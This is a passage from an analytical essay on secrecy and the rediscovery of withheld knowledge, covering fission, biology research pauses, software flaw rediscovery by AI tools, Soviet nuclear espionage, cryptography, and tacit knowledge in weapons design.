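| Speer, United States, 1942 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Purest American grade, 1942 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | – | 3.2 | 0 |

Even after the correction, the German graphite was worse than anything Fermi considered. Bothe had mistakenly attributed the boron's neutron absorption to carbon. He had burned a sample to measure the impurities left in the ash, unaware that much of the boron escapes during burning. Fermi did the same test within two weeks of him and was just as puzzled by the result.

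Publication would have helped the Germans in one respect, by giving Bothe good reason to suspect his graphite. Anderson and Fermi measured 3.0 millibarns, which Park and colleagues think was partly the result of experimental errors. Heisenberg had predicted exactly that value in 1939, but Bothe had measured a different one.

But the Germans found the boron without American help. Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen reported it in April 1941, three months after Bothe's experiment. Bothe apparently never learned of this directly, because the German army shared reports only with people it thought needed them. German secrecy may have done more to preserve the mistake than American secrecy did. In its February 1942 review, the army acknowledged the boron but still rejected carbon, saying nobody could produce it in a purer form.

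For Germany this was probably true. American graphite was made from petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining. The best came from one unusually pure Pennsylvanian source that physicists came across in the winter of 1941–42. Until then Szilard and Fermi had been seriously considering other moderators. Germany had imported American coke only until January 1940, and by 1941 it was short of coke even for steel. Heating graphite to a higher temperature removes most other impurities but not boron, and the method that removes boron dates from 1947. A reactor built with the Siemens graphite would have had to be impractically large.

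Popp and colleagues also call Bothe's measurement correct for the graphite he had, and they add cost as a reason for choosing heavy water. Germany had occupied Norway, which had the world's only large heavy-water plant, and did not pay for what it took from there. A heavy-water reactor is also more compact than a graphite one, which would have suited the navy's submarines and a site in a cave, safe from bombing. However, they date the army's choice of heavy water to May 1940 while also saying that it rested on Bothe's measurement, which he made eight months later. If May 1940 is right, Germany chose heavy water at about the time Pegram asked Fermi to keep quiet, and Bothe's experiment only confirmed the choice.

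Publishing Fermi's figure would most likely have given German physicists an earlier diagnosis of a problem they could not fix. It might also have led someone to look harder for clean carbon in 1940, while the army was still interested, and only that possibility still supports Weart's argument. A German bomb would have needed much more than clean carbon anyway. Popp and colleagues put the German project's total budget at about 10 million marks, compared with 2 billion dollars for the Manhattan Project, and argue that Germany never began a bomb programme at all.

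### Pauses that ended in rules

Biologists faced a similar choice in the early 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing what is called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, including those that might spread antibiotic resistance or insert genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. They asked for time to work out whether the experiments were safe, but did not ask anyone to keep results secret.

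In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA work could resume under precautions matched to the risk and that a few kinds of experiment should wait. The US National Institutes of Health turned this into detailed guidelines in 1976, and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not occur. Nobody is known to have broken the pause itself, but in 1977 researchers in San Francisco who were racing to isolate the insulin gene breached the guidelines by using material that the institutes had not yet certified.

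The pause was easy to keep in some ways. It lasted about seven months, it covered only part of the field, and everyone gave up the same experiments at the same time, so nobody expected to lose a discovery by waiting. The organisers were worried about accidents and left biological weapons off the agenda. In the same years, the Soviet Union was building up Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. The pause by Western academics had no visible effect on it.

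The influenza dispute of 2011 was about publishing two studies of H5N1, a bird flu that had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but hardly ever passed between people. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advised the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work.

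By the time the board advised withholding the details, Fouchier had already described his main result at a conference in September, so it was clear that such a virus was possible. Public health officials also wanted the details so that they could look for the same mutations in wild viruses, but nobody could devise a workable way to share them only with approved readers. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its mind, unanimously about Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 about Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June, about six months after the original advice.

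In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals. The pause lasted a year, until they judged that enough governments had settled on safety conditions. The debate resumed in 2014, when the US government stopped funding similar work for three years. Scientists who joined the 2012 pause expected to resume their experiments, and did, whereas those who support a permanent ban cannot expect to.

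### Restraint meant to last

In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries called in *Science* for a ban on creating mirror bacteria, and on funding attempts to create them, unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be dangerous. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed components and their DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. The group feared that immune systems would fail to recognise it, that the viruses and microbes that control ordinary bacteria could not attack it, and that it might spread without limit through people, animals and plants.

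Some members of the group had hoped to build mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had a grant for work in that direction and gave it up. Her decision is the nearest modern counterpart to Szilard withholding his own paper, but it came much earlier in the technology's development, when nobody had a finished result to lose or a rival about to publish. The group estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away and would require a large investment.

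At meetings in Paris, Manchester and elsewhere in 2025, scientists discussed which research should be restricted. The body breaks down mirror molecules slowly, so they could make long-lasting drugs. A mirror version of the ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins, would make these molecules cheaper to produce but would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. Some chemists objected that restrictions meant to prevent an organism that is still a distant prospect could stifle valuable work now. Advisers to UNESCO, the United Nations science and culture agency, recommended a precautionary moratorium on mirror cells. The 2024 call is not binding. In December 2026 it is only two years old, and its authors thought it would take a decade before someone might be able to defy it.

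The birth of gene-edited children in China shows how a norm can fail once many people have the skill to break it. In 2015 an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to use gene editing to start a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. The tools were cheap, and many laboratories could use them. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had advised against them, but none had alerted the public. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, which may deter others.

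He was one person acting on his own judgement, as in the unilateralist's curse. Nobody had withheld the technique from him, and the 2015 statement could work only by persuading everybody who knew the technique. Mirror life is currently the opposite case, because nobody has the skill to create it.

### Limits of the comparison

| Case | Who had the skill | Who broke ranks | How long restraint lasted | What outsiders did |
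|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Two groups doing the key experiment, several able to follow | Joliot-Curie's group, which never joined | Under a month | Britain and Germany began official research |
| Fission, from 1940 | American fission researchers | Nobody known, though McMillan and Abelson published just before the system took hold | Nearly six years, mostly alongside military secrecy | Germany studied reactors and found the boron itself |
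| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A limited but growing number of laboratories | Nobody known during the pause | About seven months | The Soviet Union built up a weapons programme |
| H5N1 papers, 2011 | Two laboratories, others able to follow | Nobody, since the advisers reversed their advice | About six months | Health officials asked for the details |
| Gene-edited births, 2015 | Many laboratories | He Jiankui | About three years | Courts punished him afterwards |
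| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Nobody yet | Nobody is able to | Two years so far | Chemists went on making mirror molecules |

Six cases are too few to establish that restraint lasts when the skill is rare and the request is temporary, though the table might suggest it. A true failure rate of 39% would still produce six successes in a row about one time in twenty, and at least two of these six attempts failed outright. The attempts were also not independent, because the organisers of the later ones had the earlier ones in mind. Asilomar in particular became the model that people cite whenever they propose a pause.

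These cases also do not represent all attempts at restraint. Historians know about them because someone published, protested or opened an archive. A researcher who drops a dangerous idea may leave no record, and a group whose secret has never come out leaves no public one, so the rate of success could be higher than it appears from the table. It could also be lower, because a state that obtains a withheld result has good reason not to announce it. Outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, only after senior scientists defected, from 1989 onwards.

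The hardest thing to establish is what would have happened without the restraint. Nobody ran the postponed recombinant DNA experiments during those seven months, and the later safety record suggests that most of them would have done no harm. For fission, historians at least have the surviving papers of the German programme, but they still took decades to notice that the German army had known about the boron.

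## How well-resourced actors obtain what was withheld

The German army learned about the boron in its graphite from its own physicists, without reading any American paper. A capable outsider can also guess at a secret from its holders' behavior, steal it, or hire someone who knows it. Most cases combine several of these routes, so historians can rarely say how long one route would have taken alone.

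### Independent discovery

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time. For example, four men in four countries discovered sunspots in 1611, and four physicists formulated the conservation of energy in 1847 (both quoted in Kevin Kelly's blog, The Technium). The two sociologists concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist and doesn't depend on any single inventor.

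The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, arguing that all discoveries are in principle multiple, so the ones made only once need a special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts his example of Henry Cavendish, an English physicist who left many of his results unpublished, only for other people to make the same discoveries. By about 1773 Cavendish had measured how electric force weakens with distance, and Charles Coulomb published the law about 12 years later, in 1785. In 1781 Cavendish found the relation between current and voltage that Georg Ohm published 46 years later, in 1827. Of the 264 multiple discoveries Merton collected, about a fifth came within a year of each other, and about a third were at least ten years apart.

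Lists like these include only discoveries that were made more than once. Nobody can list the discoveries that a second person would never have made, so 148 cases over several centuries could mean that multiple discovery is the rule or the exception. Merton (1963) observed that scientists, historians and lawyers had been noticing such cases for a century and a half, but their observations don't show what share of discoveries someone else would have made. Kelly, who believes in inevitability, concedes in *Progression of the Inevitable* that proving it convincingly would require running history again.

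A simple statistical version of Merton's idea shows how much the lists may miss. Suppose the number of people who independently make each possible discovery follows a Poisson distribution with average λ, so that the chance of exactly k discoverers is e^(−λ)λ^k/k!. If λ is 1, 37% of possible discoveries have no discoverer, 37% have exactly one, and 26% have two or more. Historians never see the first group, so they would find that 42% of known discoveries had more than one discoverer.

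Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles instead of relying on hand-picked lists. They looked for papers that independently displaced the same older work, meaning that later researchers cited the new papers in its place. They found that breakthroughs do tend to be made independently more than once, but the number of finders has a long tail that a Poisson distribution doesn't fit. Because some discoveries have far more independent finders than others, an average rate is little help in judging any particular secret. Two papers that displace the same older work may contain different results, but this hardly matters to a holder trying to prevent proliferation, since an outsider needs only an adequate substitute.

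### How often two parties find the same software flaw

Independent discovery can be measured better for software flaws, because developers keep records of every flaw reported to them, including those that only one person found. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. A second party had independently reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. It was only 3.5% for OpenSSL, but the project kept poor records. Two groups found its most famous flaw, Heartbleed, within days of each other in 2014, after it had been in the code for years, but OpenSSL credited only one of them.

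In the same year, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart (2017), reported a rate less than half as high. Ablon and Bogart had rare access to the stock of a private group that turned unpublished flaws into exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system.

| | Herr and colleagues | Ablon and Bogart |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | 2,679 serious flaws in four open-source products | 207 exploits from one private group |
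| What counts as rediscovery | A second party reports the flaw to its developer | An outsider finds the flaw and makes it public |
| Period observed | From the first report until the fix | Up to 14 years |
| Rate | 12.7% overall | 0.9% in 90 days, 5.8% in a year, about 40% in 14 years |

Much of the difference comes from the kinds of flaws studied. People who build exploits for governments choose flaws that are useful and likely to last, while developers receive reports of all kinds, including flaws that many people could find by chance. Herr and colleagues also count a match between any two parties, whereas Ablon and Bogart count only matches between one private group and the public.

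Ablon and Bogart's estimates of how long exploits last suggest faster rediscovery than their headline rate of 5.8% a year. They estimate an average life of 6.9 years, using a curve with a constant risk of discovery. That curve implies that 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or about 13%, become public in the first year. The 5.8% is a median across yearly periods and includes exploits whose status was unknown, while the lifetimes come from 127 exploits that were clearly either public or still secret. The true gap between the two studies may therefore be small.

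Both studies probably miss many rediscoveries. People have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is out, and criminals don't report flaws at all. The journalist Hanno Böck objected on his blog that nobody could know how many of the private group's flaws other parties had found without seeing everyone else's secret stock. The public has had one small look at a state's stock of flaws, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Herr and colleagues note that somebody else had already found one of the five serious flaws in the leak. They also warn that rediscoveries are not always independent, because researchers watch where well-known colleagues are finding flaws and look there too.

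### Duplicate reports in the age of AI

In 2026 duplicate reports became routine. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, wrote in a comment reproduced by Willison (2026) that the security list had gone from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day, most of them correct. Every day two people reported the same flaw, which he said "never happened before". Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes new kernel documentation according to which several researchers find the same flaws with AI at once, often on the same day.

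Douglas Bagnall, a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that people report "maybe a third" of its valid security flaws more than once (Bagnall 2026, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). That is well above the 12.7% figure from 2017, but his estimate is an impression, and one bounty company had already told Herr and colleagues that duplicates made up 28% of its second most severe class of flaws. Tarreau's account is stronger evidence of a change because he compares the same list over time.

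This is probably because many people now put similar questions to similar models. Discoverers who share a tool are less independent than Cavendish and Coulomb were, but this makes withholding harder, since anyone with the tool may already have the result. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested how good the tool has to be. The researchers work for AISLE, a company that sells AI flaw-finding, and used 95 real flaws that its system had found in eight projects. They gave ten cheap models the vulnerable files without describing the flaws, and counted a success only when a model identified the right code, cause and consequence.

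The best model found 65 of the 95 flaws in four attempts. GPT-OSS 20B, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models, can run on a home computer and found 40. Combining models worked better than running one repeatedly, and three inexpensive models together found 70 for $66. Flaws in programs written in C were much harder to find. The best model found 28 of 45, and all ten models missed the same nine.

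*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) reports weaker results for six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic restricted to selected partners. Given the right file, GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Cheap and public models can therefore repeat a large share of what a specialised AI system finds, but they still miss many of the deepest flaws. Neither test required the models to search a whole project, which an attacker would have to pay for.

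Nobody knows how many of the most recently found software flaws are known to only one party. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), Claude Mythos had produced 23,019 candidate flaws in 281 projects by May, and outside firms had checked only 1,900, of which 1,726 were real. TechSpot (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped uncover more than 1,000 critical flaws in major open-source projects.

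Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, proposed a rule that any security flaw found by AI is public (quoted in Peisach 2026, *Documentation*). Bagnall sees a reason to keep coordinating the fixes, because AI models also make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into an exploit. An attacker who would never have found the flaw learns from the patch that it exists and where to look.

### Silence as a clue

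Soviet physicists worked on fission openly until 1941. In 1940, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split by themselves. That year, Soviet researchers learned from a *New York Times* article how far American and German research had advanced, according to the Carnegie Corporation's (1995) summary of the historian David Holloway's work. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941) urged the government to organise military work on atomic energy, and pointed to recent research, most of it published abroad. The government did not do so, and after Germany invaded in June 1941, most physicists turned to more urgent war work.

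In 1942 Flerov looked through foreign physics journals for papers on fission and found none. According to the Linda Hall Library, he concluded that Britain, the United States and Germany must all be working on a bomb, because nobody there had published on the subject for two years. He wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union should build one too. The American physicists who had agreed in 1940 to hold back their papers had kept their results secret, but the absence of papers revealed that they were hiding something.

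Flerov was right that the Americans and the British were working on a bomb. He drew the same conclusion about the Germans from the same evidence, a lack of published research, but he was wrong if Popp and colleagues are correct that Germany never began a bomb programme. Many Western physicists had stopped publishing because they were building radar. From the missing papers he could infer that something had changed, but not how a bomb worked or whether anyone had succeeded.

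Withholding one sensitive result from an active field is easier than concealing the whole field. A group can hide the gap left by withheld papers by continuing to publish harmless work on the same subject, but Breit's committee received hardly any papers it could approve for publication.

It is also unclear how much Flerov's letter achieved, because Soviet intelligence already had better evidence when he wrote it. Scientific Russia's article marking his birthday, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, says he returned from the front in 1943, once intelligence had confirmed the Western work. His letter may have hastened a decision that the spies' evidence could have prompted without it.

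### Espionage and the Soviet programme

A Soviet source in London reported in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build an atomic bomb, according to the Carnegie Corporation. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet leaders had assumed nobody could develop such a weapon in the foreseeable future, and that the reports persuaded them to take their own physicists seriously. In early 1943 they put the physicist Igor Kurchatov in charge of a small project.

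Kurchatov read the stolen British papers in March 1943. He told the government that they would let his scientists skip several laborious stages. He combined the British papers' hints about a new element with the last articles American journals had printed on the subject, and arrived at plutonium, the idea that Louis Turner had agreed to hold back in 1940.

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled to Britain, gave the Soviet Union the most valuable material. He worked from 1944 to 1946 at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs. Plutonium from a reactor would explode too early if a gun fired two pieces of it together, so the designers surrounded a ball of plutonium with explosives that squeezed it from all sides at once, a method called implosion. Fuchs passed on the essentials of this design in June 1945, a month before the first test.

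He was one of several Soviet sources at Los Alamos. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that historians had identified another, Oscar Seborer, code-named Godsend, more than seventy years after he worked there. Having several independent sources let Soviet intelligence check their reports against each other, which mattered because its chiefs suspected a Western deception. Seborer's late identification also shows how poorly the holder of a technology can judge whether its secrets are safe. Americans had little idea how much they had lost until the Soviet cables of the 1940s were deciphered and Fuchs confessed in 1950.

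### Hiroshima as proof

Every government learned from the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 that an atomic bomb was possible. A planner who thinks a weapon would be worth ten times its cost should pay for it only if the chance of success is above 10%. Before the bombing, a sensible minister could doubt the odds were that good, but afterwards the chance was close to 100% for any country able to build the factories.

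Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin put Lavrenty Beria, his chief of police, in charge of a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. The project became the Soviet Union's first priority, and hundreds of institutes, design bureaus and plants eventually worked on it. Before the war, physicists in Kharkov, Maslov among them, had applied for official certificates as inventors of a uranium bomb. The reviewers had found their case unconvincing, but the inventions office issued the certificates after the American bombs were dropped.

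The Americans themselves published the Smyth report in August 1945. It described which methods had worked, though not how to build the weapon. A large Russian edition appeared within months, and Soviet managers could avoid some dead ends by reading it.

According to The New York Review of Books, many soldiers and politicians in the West were convinced in 1945 that the Soviet Union would need many years to build an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, spoke of up to twenty years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the scientists who had supervised the project for the government, had predicted in 1944 that another country could catch up in three or four.

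The official estimate of July 1948, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, put the earliest remotely possible date for a first Soviet bomb at mid-1950 and the most probable date at mid-1953. A CIA history records that analysts repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949. Five days later, the Soviet Union exploded its first bomb, 49 months after the first American test. According to the National Security Archive, analysts repeated the forecast again in September, three days before President Truman announced the Soviet test.

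Part of the error came from underestimating how much uranium the Soviet Union could obtain. Soviet secrecy was also tight, but the CIA's analysts did not use reports from American spies that factories in occupied Germany were making distilled calcium, which Soviet plants needed to produce uranium metal. The holder of a secret can therefore easily misjudge by several years how long it will last, even with an intelligence service looking for the answer.

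### The time that espionage saved

Copying the American plutonium bomb probably saved the Soviet Union no more than two years. A CIA review of a biography of Klaus Fuchs calls the first Soviet test, in 1949, the direct result of Soviet infiltration of the Manhattan Project. The bomb was a close copy of the American one because Beria wanted a design he knew would work. But Soviet designers also had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, which they tested in September 1951.

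The stolen bomb design may have saved the Soviet Union less time than the design work it replaced, because a design is useless without plutonium. Kurchatov's first experimental reactor started in December 1946 and the first production reactor in June 1948, and workers had separated enough plutonium for a bomb only by the middle of 1949. A team with no stolen blueprint would have spent part of that time designing its own bomb. Espionage helped more with the early choice of plutonium, which set the direction for the rest of the program.

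The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that the spies together saved the Soviet Union about two years, and Holloway estimated one to two. On those figures, perfect American security would have delayed the Soviet test to 1950 or 1951, still earlier than the most probable date in the American forecast. Even with the stolen design, the Soviet crash programme took four years, a year longer than the Manhattan Project took from the army's takeover in 1942 to the first test.

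### Hiring people who know

The Soviet Union also recruited scientists from defeated Germany, some against their will. Flerov was among the specialists who went to Germany in 1945 to study its nuclear project, according to the Nuclear Museum. Time magazine reported a rumour that 34 German scientists would help solve the manufacturing problems, and the actual number was larger. Nikolaus Riehl, who had produced uranium metal for the German project, set up the same process near Moscow. The Soviet teams took home more than a hundred tonnes of German uranium, which Kurchatov thought had saved them about a year.

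Britain gained its knowledge lawfully. About two dozen scientists from the British mission had worked at Los Alamos, including William Penney, who later led the design of the British bomb. In 1946 Congress banned sharing atomic secrets, even with Britain, but these scientists already had direct experience of the American design. Britain still did not test a bomb until October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. Its government had started later and given the project less money and labour.

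A country with capital but no experts can gain more from a single recruit. In the eighteenth century, Britain banned the export of textile machines and the emigration of skilled textile workers. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in a mill that used Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning machines, sailed to America disguised as a farm worker. His employers in Rhode Island already owned spinning machines, but they did not run properly. By the end of 1790 he had built a set that worked, almost twenty years after Arkwright opened his first mill.

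### Academics who caught up with the agencies

In cryptography, a wealthy agency withheld the technology, and people with much less money caught up. With an ordinary cipher, two people must share a key before they can write to each other in secret. In January 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed that this was unnecessary in principle, though he had no practical method. A receiver could publish one key for locking messages and keep another secret for opening them.

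Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found one in 1973, reportedly in a single evening. The receiver chooses two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n. The sender turns a message m into

c = m^n mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Anyone who knows p and q can recover m, but finding them from n is extremely hard if they are large enough. Early in 1974 his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. They choose a prime p and a number g in public, and each picks a secret number, a or b. One sends g^a mod p, the other sends g^b mod p, and both can calculate g^(ab) mod p. With p = 23, g = 5 and the secrets 6 and 15, they send 8 and 19 in the open and both arrive at 2.

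GCHQ kept all of this secret and made little use of it. In California, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman were working on the same problem, and Ralph Merkle, then a student, had begun on it separately. Colleagues warned Hellman that he was foolish to compete with the NSA's enormous budget and long head start. In November 1976, Diffie and Hellman published the idea of public keys and the same method of agreeing on a key that Williamson had found. In the spring of 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a slightly more general form of Cocks's method. None of them knew about the British work, which the government revealed only in December 1997. GCHQ kept its work secret for more than twenty years, but outside researchers had found the same ideas after three to seven.

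Differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers, stayed secret for longer. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the encrypted versions. If some differences appear more often than expected by chance, they reveal parts of the key. IBM researchers knew of the method by 1974, while designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which became the US government's standard cipher. They chose its internal tables to resist the attack. Don Coppersmith, a member of the team, explained twenty years later that the NSA had asked IBM not to publish the reasons for this choice because they would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers.

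Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, working in Israel, published the attack in 1990. They soon found that it could break DES with about 2^47 chosen messages, which is less work than trying half of the 2^56 possible keys but still impractical. When they altered the cipher's tables, even slightly, it usually became much weaker. Anyone who already understood the attack could therefore see the designers' secret in DES itself. Meanwhile, designers elsewhere had built ciphers without knowing about the attack. FEAL, a Japanese cipher from 1987, was one of the first to be broken.

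The agencies also tried persuasion. In 1981 an American panel recommended that researchers voluntarily show their cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing, much as physicists had sent theirs to Breit. Some researchers did so, but the arrangement did not apply to people in other countries. The agencies' lead was also larger for some kinds of attack than for others. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi published linear cryptanalysis, which works better against DES than differential cryptanalysis does. IBM's designers had not specially protected the tables against this attack, and probably did not know of it.

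### Money or skilled people

The academics who caught up with GCHQ and the NSA needed time and mathematical training but not much money, and their discoveries fit on a few pages. The Soviet bomb, by contrast, required reactors, mines and whole cities of workers. Money was decisive there because physicists, however skilled, could not have made plutonium without it.

How long a secret stays exclusive depends on how many capable people are working on the problem and how likely each is to solve it. If each has a 2% chance in any year, five people would need about ten years on average, and fifty would need less than two. Hiring more people or buying them better equipment shortens the wait, but money and talent don't help if the government uses them for something else. In 1941 the Soviet Union had good nuclear physicists, but one of the best was serving as a junior air force officer.

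Differential cryptanalysis may have stayed exclusive for longer than public keys because few academics studied ciphers like DES in the 1970s, and those new to the field were more excited by public keys. This is a guess, since nobody has counted them. AI has made it even harder to count the people working on a problem, because a person with $66 and no special training can now help search for software flaws.

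A well-resourced actor is best defined relative to a task, as one that has the necessary equipment and enough skilled people, or adequate tools in their place, already working on the problem. By that definition, a few university mathematicians were well-resourced in 1976, unlike a rich government that had never considered the problem.

### Delays and the routes that ended them

The table gives the time between the first holder's success and the first known success by an outsider. It leaves out secrets that nobody else has yet obtained, so its delays are probably shorter than those of withheld capabilities in general. The private exploits row gives a median from Ablon and Bogart, and the quantum circuits row refers to Google's withheld 2026 work.

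| What the holder had | First holder | Outsider who obtained it | Delay in years | Route that ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohm's law | Cavendish, 1781 | Ohm, 1827 | 46 | Independent discovery |
| Water-powered spinning | Arkwright, 1771 | Slater's American employers, 1790 | 19 | Hiring |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | 16 | Independent discovery |
| Law of electric force | Cavendish, 1773 | Coulomb, 1785 | 12 | Independent discovery |
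| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Britain, 1952 | 7 | Scientists returning from Los Alamos |
| Idea of public keys | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 7 | Independent discovery |
| Private software exploits | One private group, 2002–2016 | Various | 5 | Mostly independent discovery |
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 | Espionage, proof of possibility and a crash programme |
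| Public-key encryption using primes | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 3.5 | Independent discovery |
| Agreeing on a key in public | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 3 | Independent discovery |
| Efficient quantum circuits | Google, 2026 | Schrottenloher, 2026 | 0.2 | Independent work after Google's announcement |
| Linux flaws found with AI | Various, 2026 | Other users of similar tools | Often less than a day | Independent use of the same tools |

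## What slows even a rich state

Britain took five years, from 1947 to 1952, to build an atomic bomb that some of its scientists had helped to design. Those scientists wrote a working manual from memory, so American secrecy accounts for only part of the five years. Keeping a secret delays an outsider only by the extra time the outsider needs to work without it. The rest of the delay comes from obstacles that would exist even if the holder published everything.

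### Skill that documents do not convey

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice and contact with experts, because documents do not convey it. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not write instructions that would teach someone else. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons depend on such skill. They studied the history of the early programmes and interviewed designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory.

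The physicists who planned Los Alamos expected the design to be easy. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought that once there was enough plutonium, it would be obvious how to put a bomb together. According to the version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the first plan provided for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, largely because the physicists had underestimated the engineering.

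By the late 1980s American designers had computer programs of up to a million lines and the results of decades of test explosions. They still called a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion came within 25% of it. A new designer with a background in the relevant physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job fully, working beside older colleagues who knew which parts of a calculation to trust. One designer tried and failed to put this knowledge into a secret textbook. Two estimates put the number of good designers in the whole country at about fifty and about seventy.

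The designers had a motive for describing their work this way. A ban on nuclear testing was under discussion, and the more their judgement depended on tests, the stronger the case against a ban. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that judgement mattered. A more serious limitation of this evidence is that the designers worked on compact, efficient weapons, which fail if anything is slightly wrong. A first bomb can be large and inefficient, and its physics tolerates larger errors.

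The history of simpler bombs is therefore better evidence. The British tried to copy the Nagasaki bomb and at first planned for fewer than 400 staff in all their atomic research. By 1952 they had more than 5,000, with over 1,000 working on the weapon. They knew what the finished parts should be like but often didn't know how to make them. For example, none of them could make a container that molten plutonium would not corrode. They also changed the design twice. The table gives the dates from MacKenzie and Spinardi's study, some of which are approximate.

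| Country | Start | First bomb or test | Years | Known help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A stolen description of the American design |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | Physicists who had worked on producing material |
| China | 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training and plant designs, but little on the weapon |
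| India | 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Uncertain |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | Uncertain |

No other country built a bomb as quickly as the United States, although everyone after 1945 knew a bomb was possible and could skip some of the alternatives the Americans had tried. These times do not show the effect of tacit knowledge alone, because each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium. MacKenzie and Spinardi decline to estimate how long the design alone takes. They also report that other countries' first tests all seem to have worked, which counts against the theory that practice is essential. Livermore's first tests, in 1953 and 1954, failed or disappointed even though its staff could read everything written at Los Alamos, but Livermore had chosen to try new designs instead of copying old ones.

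A skill that exists only in people can die out with them. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that the bomb would be partly "uninvented" if all nuclear weapon design stopped and the last experienced designers retired without training successors. A government that wanted to build it again would still have the documents but would have to repeat much of the original work, and other countries might notice before it finished.

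Mackenzie and Spinardi qualify this claim heavily. Such a government would still know that the bomb works, and a nuclear power industry would have kept some of the skills alive. A crude weapon might not need most of the skills. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article of the same year, they accept that someone willing to take short cuts could perhaps build such a weapon reasonably quickly. They say that South Africa took some short cuts, but it still needed about eight years.

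### Three physicists and a paper bomb

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory set out to learn whether a small country could design a nuclear bomb without secret information. It hired two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, and gave them access to public literature and unclassified computing help. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to get the bomb.

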